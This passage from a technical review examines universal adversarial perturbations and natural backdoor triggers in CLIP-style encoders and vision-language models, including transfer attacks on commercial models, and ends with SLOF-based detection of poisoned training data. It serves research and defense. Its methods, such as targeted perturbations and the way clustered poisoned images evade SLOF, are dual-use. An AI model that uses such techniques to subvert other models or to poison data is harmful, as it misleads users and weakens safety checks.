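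Huang and colleagues also computed visible patches, and perturbations with a penalty on their total size instead of a limit on each pixel. With the pool of 64 encoders, the average loss reached 96.0% for patches and 89.7% for the size-penalized perturbations. They take this as further evidence that larger pools help, but they also relaxed the penalties as the pools grew. The penalty on a patch's area was a third as heavy with 64 encoders as with 16, so the best patch may have succeeded partly because it was bigger.

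### Effects on LLaVA and BLIP2

X-Transfer computes its perturbations without using any vision-language model, but they also disrupt models that take their image encoder from CLIP or a related model. The next table gives the relative losses for the pool of 64. CIDEr measures caption quality by comparing a model's captions with captions written by people.

| Model | Image encoder | Captions, best earlier attack | Captions, X-Transfer | Answers to questions, X-Transfer |
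|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 17.2% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 22.9% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA ViT-G/14 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | EVA ViT-G/14 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 53.7% |

The captions are for MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and the questions come from the OK-VQA test. The two models in each pair have the same type of encoder, yet one lost about twice as much caption quality as the other, so the damage depends heavily on the rest of the system. The language part may recover some of what the encoder still represents, as it does when LLaVA names an object correctly despite a misleading word. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 also use different image sizes, so the perturbation is stretched by different amounts.

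### Lost information or a common target?

An untargeted perturbation could cause these losses without acting as a trigger, either by scattering the embeddings in different directions or by erasing the content of every image.

The untargeted perturbation often makes an encoder give most images the same label. When Huang and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder labelled 99.2% of perturbed CIFAR-100 images as "ray" (the fish), 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as "ship", and 76.0% of images in a set of German traffic signs as the warning for ice. On ImageNet, the most common label was "jay" (the bird), but only 18.0% of images received it.

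Huang and colleagues conclude that these perturbations do not consistently steer the encoder to one class. That is true across datasets, since no single concept covers a ray, a ship and an ice warning, but within CIFAR-100 the behaviour is very consistent. Both observations make sense if the perturbation moves most embeddings into the same region, far from any of the usual class descriptions. The label then depends on which description in the list is nearest. With 100 classes, one description may be clearly nearest, but with 1,000 classes many are almost equally near, and what is left of the original image can decide between them.

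But the perturbation could also produce this result by erasing information from the images. If the encoder represents every perturbed image like a blank one, it will assign them all to the class nearest to a blank image. Comparing the labels with those for plain grey or noisy images would help separate the two explanations.

The captions suggest that the perturbation adds content as well as removing it. In Huang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 describe different perturbed landscapes as the cover of a book or an album, often with a garbled title. "Dust jacket" was also the second most common predicted label on ImageNet, at 3.4%. Some of the original scene can survive, such as a river on the supposed book cover. These are a few selected examples, but three models with different language parts would be unlikely to produce such similar descriptions if the encoder's output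 were only noise.

Targeted perturbations give clearer evidence, because the attacker chooses the target in advance. Huang and colleagues used ten sentences as targets, among them "A great white shark flying over a bridge". They added each sentence to each dataset's list of classes and counted how often the encoder chose it. Averaged over nine encoders, eight datasets and ten sentences, the encoder chose the target 75.8% of the time with the pool of 16 and 80.4% with the pool of 64. The encoders matched different images to one description even though nobody had tampered with them. Huang and colleagues describe such a perturbation as a backdoor trigger that works at test time.

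The effect is weaker when the target competes with more alternatives. The success rate was 100.0% on CIFAR-10 but 57.2% on ImageNet, just over half. A search test also shows that the perturbation doesn't bring every embedding close to the target. Huang and colleagues perturbed one randomly chosen image in a collection of 3,900 and then searched the collection for the target sentence. An image whose embedding closely matched the sentence should have ranked at or near the top, but the average rank was 167.5. A few complete failures could account for much of that, since a single image ranked near the bottom can raise the average a lot.

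Vision-language models reproduce the target's concept more reliably than its wording. Given a city skyline with the shark perturbation, LLaVA described a shark flying over a city and MiniGPT-4 described a skyline with a shark in the sky. When the target was a sentence threatening to destroy all of someone's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags. Huang and colleagues say the captions closely match the targets, but the BLEU-4 scores they report are modest. BLEU-4 measures shared sequences of up to four words on a scale of 0 to 100, and the averages for MSCOCO with the largest pool ranged from 11.3 for MiniGPT-4 to 17.8 for OpenFlamingo.

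### Buildings, letters and cheese

Untargeted perturbations usually look like meaningless texture, but those from X-Transfer often show shapes like buildings, mixed with marks that resemble letters but spell nothing. The shapes become clearer as the pool grows, and clearer patterns tend to be more effective.

CLIP often gives the perturbed images labels related to cheese, even though the patterns look like buildings to people. On a dataset of 101 dishes, the most common labels for perturbed images were cheese plate, grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake, which together covered 43.7% of the images. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes that includes building categories, CLIP labeled 30.7% of the images "cheese factory". Huang and colleagues suggest that the ice warning on the traffic signs may come from some similarity to cheese, but this is a guess.

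The patterns seem to reflect something stored in the encoders and not just the pictures used in the attack. Huang and colleagues repeated the computation with four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on captioned satellite and aerial images, and the perturbations looked like such images whether they were optimised on ImageNet photographs or on the aerial images themselves. The resemblance was judged by eye on a small number of patterns, and it doesn't explain why encoders trained on general web data produce building-like patterns. Huang and colleagues speculate that such patterns are especially effective against these encoders, but they can't check this against the training data, which is too large and too poorly documented.

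### Newer attacks on vision-language models

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about whether a universal perturbation can make a vision-language model produce a chosen output. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the more successful attack, which uses a picture as the target instead of a sentence. Lu, Yu and colleagues computed each perturbation on several public image encoders, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps, and then tried it on commercial models whose weights they could not see.

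For each of 100 target pictures, the researchers computed a perturbation from 20 ordinary images and tested it on 30 others. The attack succeeded on 61.7% of the test images with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. An older type of universal perturbation, which they adapted for comparison, succeeded on 38.0%, 36.8% and 8.7% respectively. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are no longer current, so these rates may not hold for today's systems.

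The definition of success was lenient. The victim model captioned both the attacked image and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity of the two captions above 0.3. On GPT-4o, the average similarity was only 0.27. At least one of three keywords for the target picture appeared in 52.0% of cases, and all three appeared in 9.9%. As with X-Transfer, the captions reflected the general idea of the target far more often than its details.

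Lu and colleagues also show that fitting a universal perturbation to a wider variety of images helps it work on new ones. When they used only two images, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 95.0% of attempts with those two and 9.0% with new images. With 20 images, the success rate fell to 85.5% on the images used but rose to 61.7% on new ones. A perturbation fitted to very few images can exploit details that other images lack.

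Perturbations for different targets may have something in common. Lu and colleagues first searched for a shared starting pattern from which the optimisation could quickly reach many different targets. Starting from that pattern, 50 rounds of optimisation gave a success rate of 54.7% on GPT-4o, compared with 52.0% for 300 rounds starting from zero.

The other study, *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), found that adding faint noise to images often disrupted models' answers but very rarely controlled them. For each target phrase, such as a web address, Liu and Lao computed an image that made several open models output the phrase whatever the question. They then used an existing tool to turn that image into noise that could be added to ordinary photographs. In 6,615 comparisons between answers with and without the noise, the wording changed in 66.4%. Anything related to the target phrase appeared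 in only 50 answers (0.756%), and the phrase itself in 2. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a model would normally transcribe text anyway.

These figures don't contradict the targeted results for X-Transfer, because a web address is a much harder target than the idea of a shark. The tool that makes the noise also works with CLIP features, which convey general concepts better than exact strings, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that this step partly erases the phrase. Their study casts more doubt on high success rates that count any change in the answer than on targeted perturbations in general.

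The 66.4% also averages two extremes. A third of the comparisons used BLIP-2, and none of its 2,205 answers changed, while nearly all the other models' answers did. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's lower image resolution or the narrow connection between its encoder and language part may have filtered out the noise. Yet BLIP-2 lost the most caption quality of the four models in Huang and colleagues' test, which used a stricter pixel limit. It isn't immune to universal perturbations in general, so the result probably has more to do with this particular noise than with the model. It is also surprising that no answers changed at all, so a technical fault would be worth ruling out.

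*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to prompts that contain several images. It computes two perturbations on the model Mantis-CLIP and adds them to only some of the images in each prompt. Its loss increases the language part's attention to the perturbed images, so that the disturbance spreads to the clean ones. With the same limit of 12 steps, the models gave wrong answers in 75.8% of cases, averaged over seven models and five tests, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks.

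On one of these tests, Mantis-CLIP was wrong in 73.4% of cases with Ishmam and colleagues' perturbations and 52.8% with X-Transfer's. This comparison favours Ishmam and colleagues, because they had optimised their perturbations on Mantis-CLIP. These error rates also can't be compared directly with X-Transfer's relative losses. If the error rates count every wrong answer, they include questions the model would have got wrong without an attack.

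Universal attacks can also cover text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines an image perturbation with a fixed word that replaces one word in each text. Such a word is closer to a usable text trigger than a free vector inserted into CLIP's text encoder, because anyone can type it.

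## Where do unplanted triggers come from?

Researchers have not yet isolated what causes natural triggers. The main candidates are regularities in the training data, the network architecture, the training objective, and the geometry of models with very many inputs. More than one of these can contribute. For example, the data might determine what a trigger looks like, while the geometry makes it likely that some trigger exists. But changing one part of the training should have different effects under each explanation.

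| Explanation | How a trigger arises | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A pattern that keeps appearing with one class or caption becomes strong evidence for it | Models trained on the same data share triggers, and removing the pattern from the data weakens them |
| Architecture | The way a network combines parts of an image lets some patterns outweigh the rest | Triggers work best on networks of the same type, even if the training data differ |
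| Training objective | The loss rewards any cue that identifies the right answer | A different loss on the same data produces different triggers |
| Geometry | Small effects add up over thousands of input values | Nearly every model has triggers for nearly every target, even if nothing in its data is unusual |

### 315 triggers in downloaded models

Much of the evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who searched 56 models that they had downloaded from the internet. Of these, 20 were ImageNet classifiers from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and 20 were classifiers for CIFAR-10. Another 14 sorted text by sentiment or topic, and two analysed computer code. The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. (Their 2024 version gives the same total for 54 models, apparently leaving out the two for code.)

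They used 20 known planted attacks as a guide. For each form of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter, they optimised the pattern until the clean model produced the target label. Most searches on ImageNet models used 300 sample images, and most on CIFAR-10 models used 100. They counted a trigger as valid only if it was no larger than the planted one it was modelled on.

One of the triggers is a patch for VGG16, an older convolutional network. The patch covers 0.9% of the image, about 22 pixels square, and made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single wrong class. A planted patch in a poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image. Tao and colleagues conclude that the natural trigger is easier to exploit, but the comparison is uneven because they optimised the natural patch for the model. An attacker who poisons data usually picks a pattern first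 and trains the model to respond to it.

Text classifiers were vulnerable too. Adding the word "tomatoes" made one sentiment model misclassify about 90% of film reviews, labeling positive ones as negative. The word may work partly because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, the source of one of the test sets, though Tao and colleagues don't discuss this. In all 14 text models, they found triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

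The results for the 20 CIFAR-10 models depend on the form of the trigger. Random guessing would produce the target label about 10% of the time.

| Form of trigger | Average success rate | Range over 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 95.5% | 73.5–99.6% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Faint second picture or pattern | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% |
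| Periodic signal | 68.7% | 39.3–86.3% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

These figures overstate the typical case, because Tao and colleagues tried five or six targets per model and the table gives only the best result for each model. Patches, though, had a success rate above 80% for almost every target. The targets were picked at random, so an accident affecting one class, such as a single picture repeated in the training data, can't be the general cause.

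Warping was the exception, and Tao and colleagues suggest that it failed because such distortions don't occur in the real world, which would fit the data explanation. But they designed a new kind of trigger that changes an image's frequencies, mostly the high ones, and leaves marks like raindrops or ripples. It had an average success rate of 89.4% on the CIFAR-10 models. Few photographs of cars or frogs contain ripples like these, so a trigger apparently doesn't have to resemble anything common in the training images.

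### Varying the data, the architecture and the training

Tao and colleagues concluded that unplanted triggers come mainly from the dataset, and that architecture and learning procedure contribute less. They ran all the experiments on CIFAR-10 because their hardware couldn't train an ImageNet model from scratch with some of the settings, such as large batch sizes.

The researchers first computed triggers that worked on three different convolutional networks at once, then tested them on five others. Most of the triggers succeeded on more than 70% of images. A trigger that altered the image's overall style, aimed at every class, did worse, but still succeeded on about half the images in the networks where it was weakest. All eight networks were trained on the same pictures, which could explain the result, but so could anything else they shared, including convolutional layers and a similar training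 loss. The researchers would have needed networks of the same design trained on different pictures to tell these explanations apart.

The 2024 version of the study by Tao and colleagues adds an experiment that varies the training data. They trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training images, and computed a patch for each. All three patches were mostly blue. Each patch succeeded on 92% to 95% of images with the model used to compute it and on 81% to 96% with the other two.

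The shared colour suggests that the models had learned something specific from the data. But two random 80% samples share about 64% of the full dataset, which is 80% of each sample, and any regularity in the full dataset would be almost equally common in each sample. The experiment shows that triggers don't depend on which images happen to be left out, but not what would happen if the researchers removed a suspected pattern altogether.

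The architecture experiments gave mixed results. Triggers that Tao and colleagues computed on two VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks but mostly much worse on networks from other families. The DenseNet family behaved similarly. One patch worked across all the families, and the researchers took this as a sign that it came from the dataset. By the same reasoning, though, the triggers that worked well only within their own family should count as evidence that those triggers came from the architecture.

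A comparison between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer suggests that there is more than one kind of natural trigger. Patches computed on the ResNet looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer. A patch computed on the transformer showed recognisable features of the target class and succeeded on 80.4% of images with the transformer and 72.4% with the ResNet. The data explanation fits this patch well, since both networks had to learn what the target class looks like. The random-looking patches seem to depend more on how a particular kind of network processes pixels.

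Tao and colleagues tested the effect of the learning procedure by retraining a ResNet-18 with different batch sizes, learning rates, optimisers and other settings, changing one at a time. They then applied triggers computed before the retraining. Smaller batches reduced the triggers' success rates by around 20%, and most other changes had less effect. However, this measured only whether the old triggers still worked. A retrained model on which an old trigger failed might have had an equally strong trigger of its own.

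### What carries over to multimodal encoders

None of Tao and colleagues' causal experiments used an encoder like CLIP. Huang and colleagues' targeted perturbations show that such encoders have natural triggers, but the causes could be different. CLIP's training data are far larger than CIFAR-10 and have captions that can mention almost anything, rather than ten fixed labels.

Tao and colleagues suspected that their models had overfitted to superficial features of a small dataset and suggested that more varied data might help. CLIP was trained on far more varied data and still has natural triggers, so a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. Training data do appear to influence what the triggers look like, since encoders fine-tuned on aerial pictures yielded perturbations that looked like aerial pictures.

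The evidence that unplanted triggers come from architecture is weaker for CLIP than for the CIFAR-10 models. Perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on a varied pool of encoders also worked on ResNets and transformers outside the pool. But they selected for perturbations that fool many architectures at once, so we can infer little from their results about how many other triggers work on only one.

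Tao and colleagues studied the learning procedure but never replaced the classification loss, so their results provide almost no evidence about the effect of the training objective. They do show that ordinary classifiers have natural triggers, so a contrastive loss isn't necessary for them. The choice of loss might still affect which triggers an encoder has. SigLIP encoders, which are trained with a different loss, were somewhat less affected by written words than CLIP encoders trained on the same data.

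*From What to How* (2025) also suggests that CLIP's weaknesses differ from those of classifiers. It describes more than 220 failures involving ambiguous words, compound nouns, writing in images, or objects and scenes that often appear with a class. CLIP resisted misleading visual associations better than linear classifiers, but writing and ambiguous words affected it much more. This could be due to the contrastive loss or to the captions, which are hard to separate because a model can't learn to match captions without training on them.

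The text results apply least to multimodal encoders. A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so a trigger only has to push a review across one boundary. CLIP's text encoder outputs an embedding of hundreds of numbers, and a trigger would have to move the embeddings of very different sentences close to the same target.

### Why high dimension helps an attacker

The geometric explanation starts from the number of values in an image. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them. Suppose a simple linear classifier computes its "banana" score as a weighted sum of these values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight $w_i$ is either +1 or −1. If an attacker changes each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

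$$\Delta s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i) = \epsilon\, n$$

With a change of 12 steps out of 255, $\epsilon$ is 0.047 and the score rises by about 7,080. This is nearly 400 times the typical effect of random noise that has the same strength and looks equally faint. The noise would typically change the score by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, or about 18, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out.

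A small patch can also have a large effect. A patch 22 pixels square contains only 1,452 values, but the attacker can replace them entirely. If the replacement shifts the values by an average of 0.5 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 726, about 40 times the effect of the random noise.

In this linear model, the same pattern works on every image because the weights don't depend on the image. Real networks are not linear, so the most effective change differs from one image to another. A universal perturbation requires these changes to have a lot in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed their perturbations to correlations between the shapes of the decision boundary near different images. This explains how one pattern can fool a network on many images, but not whether the correlations come from the data, the architecture or the training.

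High input dimension may also explain why attackers can choose almost any target. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues argue that forcing a particular wrong label takes only slightly more distortion than causing any error at all. In their experiments, the difference shrank as the input dimension grew. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' success with randomly chosen targets, although attacking one image is easier than finding a trigger that works on thousands. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from geometry and the data distribution or from neural network architecture.

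Adversarial training partly tests where unplanted triggers come from. It trains a model on images perturbed to mislead it, which changes how the model responds to small changes but keeps the underlying pictures the same. Tao and colleagues examined five ResNet-50 models trained this way at different strengths. At low strengths, patches still succeeded on more than 70% of images. At the highest strength, the search found only patches that exceeded the size limit, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

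The pictures in the dataset therefore don't fully determine how vulnerable a model is. Geometry alone doesn't explain the results either, because it predicts that effective patterns exist but not that three separately trained models will all have blue ones, or that a transformer's patch will show features of the target class.

### The perturbation as the dominant feature

We can also treat a universal perturbation as the main feature of the altered picture and the photograph as noise. People see the photograph as the main feature because the perturbation is barely visible, but the model's output depends on how much each contributes to the scores.

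Let $m(x)$ be the margin on clean image $x$, meaning the score of the right class minus the score of the target. Suppose the perturbation raises the target's score relative to the right class by roughly the same amount, $c$, on every image. The target then wins whenever

$$c > m(x)$$

If the margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a shift of 0.03 changes the label of about 16% of images, a shift of 0.05 changes half, and a shift of 0.09 changes almost 98%. At 0.09, differences between photographs hardly affect the result. A modest increase in the shift a perturbation causes can therefore turn an occasional error into a near-universal one.

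This account fits the 99.2% of perturbed CIFAR-100 images that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled "ray". It fits less well when LLaVA describes a perturbed skyline as a shark flying over a city, because the city still comes from the photograph. Recording the class scores for the photograph alone, the perturbation on a plain grey background, and the two combined would test the account directly. If the perturbation is dominant, the combined scores should resemble those for the perturbation alone.

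Even if the account is right, it describes how a perturbation overrides the input, not where the dominant feature comes from. The model may have learned that feature from its data, like the class features in the transformer's patch, or the feature could be a pattern that no training image contained.

### When does a shortcut become a trigger?

By the same inequality, a shortcut becomes a trigger only if it adds more than the margin to a label's score. A cue such as a bird feeder may add a little to the score for "hummingbird" without ever outweighing a clearly visible object. To be a trigger, it must also exceed the margin when someone moves it into unrelated pictures, without the garden and the small bird that usually accompany it.

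A model rarely learns from ordinary training data which of two conflicting cues to follow. If feeders mostly appear with hummingbirds, the feeder and the bird support the same answer, and relying on either lowers the loss. But when poisoned data include a picture of a dog with a checkerboard added and a caption about a banana, the model can lower the loss only by giving the checkerboard more weight than the dog. A natural shortcut could still gain that much weight, but nothing in ordinary data specifically requires it.

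*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) shows how much difference the labels make. Despite the title, its backdoors count as planted in this report's terms. The researchers wanted to study physical triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses, without staging thousands of photographs, so they looked for objects that already appear alongside many others in ImageNet and Open Images, a large public collection in which each picture has labels for several objects.

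Wenger and colleagues represented each dataset as a network in which every object is a point and each link records how many pictures two objects share. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of skateboards, guitars, scarves, motorcycles and high heels. They then chose a set of those objects that seldom appear with one another, so that the model wouldn't confuse their effects with that of the jeans. They gave the pictures containing jeans a false target label and trained a model on these and correctly labelled pictures without jeans. They report that models trained this way behave like those trained on specially photographed data.

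A natural shortcut needs an object that appears mostly with one class, while an object that appears with many classes is convenient for an attacker. Suppose 1,000 pictures contain jeans, with 200 for each of the five objects. Before the relabelling, jeans don't help a model distinguish the five. After an attacker gives all 1,000 pictures the same false label, jeans predict that label perfectly and the five objects predict it badly.

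*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) gives examples of cues that are closer to natural triggers. Four ImageNet models classified web pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Eucalyptus leaves were classified as "koala", graffiti as "freight car" and a printed label as "hard disc". Most of these pictures were an easy test because they contained no other object with its own ImageNet class. Some did, including a feeder with bees on it and leaves with a grasshopper, and the models still predicted the class associated with the cue.

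### Does the background override the object in CLIP?

Backgrounds are the best-studied visual shortcut in CLIP. The 2024 dataset CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP models did well on animals in common surroundings and significantly worse on those in uncommon ones, and that the dataset's creators took this as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background.

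The photographs differ in more than their backgrounds, though. As *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes, CounterAnimal consists of unedited natural pictures, so the bear on grass is not the same bear in the same pose as the one on snow. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap remained even after the animals were cropped and the backgrounds replaced with grey. The original backgrounds can't explain that remaining gap, so some of the animals in the uncommon group must be harder to recognise. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly objects that the dataset separates easy pictures from hard ones instead of isolating the effect of context. It introduces a set of controlled variants, COVAR, to measure that effect more directly.

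Other experiments alter the background of a given picture. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 by adding noise to regions known to be misleading cues for a class. In 16 of its examples of background cues, accuracy fell by between 26 and 75 percentage points. The model evidently used those regions, unless the noise also interfered with its recognition of the object. Even if the model needs a familiar background to recognize an object, the experiment doesn't show that the background could make it assign that class to a different object.

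Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found that the background behind a bird shifted the model's margin, which is the lead of its top answer over the runner-up. They tested CLIP encoders from OpenAI and LAION and a SigLIP encoder on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They placed the same bird on different backgrounds and used swaps between backgrounds of the same type as a control.

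They also let each model decline to answer when its margin was too small, with the threshold set to aim for answers on 80% of pictures. On the combination of bird and background that each model answered least often, its answer rate was below its average by 13.3 percentage points for OpenAI's CLIP, 15.6 for SigLIP and 22.0 for LAION's CLIP. These effects on confidence are substantial but well short of a trigger. In its worst group, OpenAI's CLIP was wrong on 28.1% of the pictures it answered, so even if the background caused all of those errors, the bird still determined most of the answers.

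*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) found that the background influenced CLIP ViT-B/32 more than the person's action did. It used videos that combine a person performing one action with the background of another. Given the middle frame and 400 actions to choose from, CLIP chose the background's action in 15.07% of cases and the person's in 4.32%. Chance would be 0.25%, so the background clearly had an effect, but in about 80% of cases CLIP chose an action that matched neither. SigLIP2, a newer encoder, gave similar results.

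Some backgrounds had a much stronger effect. With the background from weather forecast videos, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" in 89.09% of cases and named the person's actual action in 3.64%. As the data explanation predicts, the bias tended to be high for visually distinctive backgrounds that consistently went with one action, as a toilet does with cleaning a toilet, and low for backgrounds that could accompany many actions.

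The weather background passes both tests for a trigger in a limited sense, since it outweighed the person and worked with people from other videos. There may have been few videos, because the percentages would fit 49 and 2 out of 55. A background also fills much of the frame, and a single still may not show what the person is doing. Many people shown someone in front of a weather map would probably give the same answer as CLIP, so Tao and colleagues' condition about human perception would probably not hold. Pasting a small piece of the weather map into unrelated photographs would be a stricter test.

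### Signals computed from the dataset alone

If data cause natural triggers, we should be able to find some of them by studying the dataset alone, without using a model. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, tried this with ImageNet. They looked for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and added the remaining signals to images. The signals changed models' predictions in predictable ways, and their effects were more targeted than those of generic image damage.

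Most of the other evidence relies on optimising patterns against a model, which can exploit any irregularity in the model, including ones unrelated to the data. Mandal and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving their patterns from the statistics of the source dataset instead. The patterns still affected both convolutional networks and transformers, which is hard to explain by the quirks of one architecture.

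The strength of the effect is less clear. According to a summary on the document-sharing site DocShare, the patterns moved the target class up the models' rankings and into the top few answers, but didn't consistently make it the first answer. If that is right, they are mostly shortcut features and not triggers, since they raise the target's score but not by enough to reliably put it first. The dataset's statistics would then explain only part of what an optimiser can achieve with access to the model, and architecture, training or geometry would have to explain the rest.

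A pattern linked to a class may also contain a real trace of the class. The average of many koala photographs, for example, might preserve a grey blur in the middle with green around it. Adding this average to another picture would be a little like adding a faint koala, so a higher "koala" score would be partly justified. A study of colours or frequencies unrelated to the animal would give clearer evidence of a flaw in the dataset. The work also concerns ImageNet models, so it doesn't show whether similar signals exist in CLIP's training data or affect its embeddings.

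### Retraining without the suspected data

The most direct way to tell the explanations apart is to remove a suspected pattern from the data, retrain the same model, and search for the trigger again. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did this.

The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions would be a good first case. One group of models would train on the dataset with all but one copy of the repeated picture removed and all the unrelated cakes kept. If every cake were removed, the encoder would learn less about cakes, which might itself make it harder to push towards one. A second group would train on data with the same number of random pairs removed, and a third on the full dataset. All three groups would need the same architecture, loss and number of training steps.

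Each group needs several training runs because triggers vary from run to run. Based on the compute per model that Huang and colleagues reported, five runs for each of the three groups would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, less than they used for their set of planted attacks. The trigger searches would also have to start from the same patterns, use the same size limit and include an unrelated target as a control.

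If repetition created the cake trigger, its success rate should fall in the models trained on a single copy and stay about the same in those trained with random removals. If the rate hardly changes in either group, the repeated pictures were not important. The search might also find an equally strong trigger that no longer looks like the repeated cake. In that case, the data would determine what the trigger looks like, but something else would make the encoder vulnerable.

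Researchers could use the cleaned dataset to test the other explanations. Training a ResNet and a transformer on it would show the effect of architecture, and switching from CLIP's loss to SigLIP's would show the effect of the objective. To test the geometric explanation, they could train on smaller and larger versions of the same images and compare how strong a perturbation has to be at each size.

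Testing other suspected causes requires different changes to the training data. For written words, researchers could paint over the text in training images, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with their test photographs, and keep the captions. For backgrounds, they could paste objects into new scenes so that no background appears more often with one class than with another. OpenAI has not released the training data for its CLIP models, so outsiders can run these experiments only on encoders trained on public data.

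## How can a defender find a trigger?

A company that trains its own encoder can search the training data for poisoned examples. If it downloads a finished encoder instead, it usually can't see the data, so it has to search the model for a trigger or check each incoming image. With a complete vision-language model, it can also examine the text the model produces. Researchers have built detectors for all of these situations, most of them designed to find planted backdoors.

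### With the training data: isolated images

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a dataset of 2.3 million image–caption pairs contains about 230 poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues look for them using the encoder's own embeddings. They first train CLIP on the suspect data as usual, so the model learns the backdoor. They then compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 training pairs and measure how isolated its embedding is. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate.

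Contrastive training gives pictures with similar content similar embeddings, so a photo of a beach will have other beach photos near it in almost any large batch. The embedding of a picture with a checkerboard trigger depends mostly on the checkerboard, which puts it far from the clean pictures. It would be close to other pictures with the checkerboard, but these are rare. If 0.01% of pairs have the trigger, there is about an 81% chance that the other 2,047 pairs in the batch are all clean.

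The simplest measure of isolation is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, or $k$-dist. Some clean images also have a large $k$-dist because they show unusual subjects, and their neighbours tend to be isolated too. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing an image's $k$-dist with those of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

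Here $q$ is the image under test and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much higher score makes it suspicious.

Suppose embeddings are points on a line, with four clean images at 0, 1, 2 and 3, a poisoned one at 10, and $k$ = 2. The poisoned image's two nearest neighbours are at 3 and 2, so its $k$-dist is 8. Those neighbours have $k$-dists of 2 and 1, so the poisoned image's score is (8/2 + 8/1)/2 = 6. The clean image at 2 has a $k$-dist of 1, and its neighbours at 1 and 3 have $k$-dists of 1 and 2, so its score is (1/1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75.

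Two more poisoned images, at 10.1 and 10.2, would hide the first one by lowering its $k$-dist from 8 to 0.2 and its score from 6 to 1.5. With $k$ = 3, its $k$-dist would rise to 7 because its third-nearest neighbour is clean.

Huang and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 50%. When they poisoned 10% of the data with the checkerboard, a batch contained about 205 poisoned images, and SLOF with $k$ = 16 reached an AUC of only 63.0%. Raising $k$ to 256 increased the AUC to 99.99%, as the example suggests.

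But rarity can't be the whole explanation. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch contains about 102 poisoned images, more than enough to supply all 16 neighbours, and the AUC was still 99.87%. Poisoned images must have been fairly far from one another as well as from the clean ones.

The next table gives SLOF's results on Conceptual Captions at the poisoning rates used for the planted attacks described earlier. "False alarms" is the share of clean images that the defender would flag to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

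| Trigger | ResNet-50: AUC | ResNet-50: false alarms | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.9% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 97.10% | 11.2% | 71.48% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.85% | 0.30% | 96.59% | 22.1% |
| Colour filter | 99.61% | 0.27% | 97.71% | 12.8% |
| Faint second picture | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.7% |
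| Periodic signal | 99.69% | 0.04% | 97.33% | 13.0% |

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections, because poisoned images are so rare. For the patch on ResNet-50, a threshold that catches about 218 of the 230 poisoned images also flags some 5,750 clean ones. A defender who only wants to clean the data can accept losing 6,000 of 2.3 million images, but the flagged images would not by themselves show that an attack had taken place.

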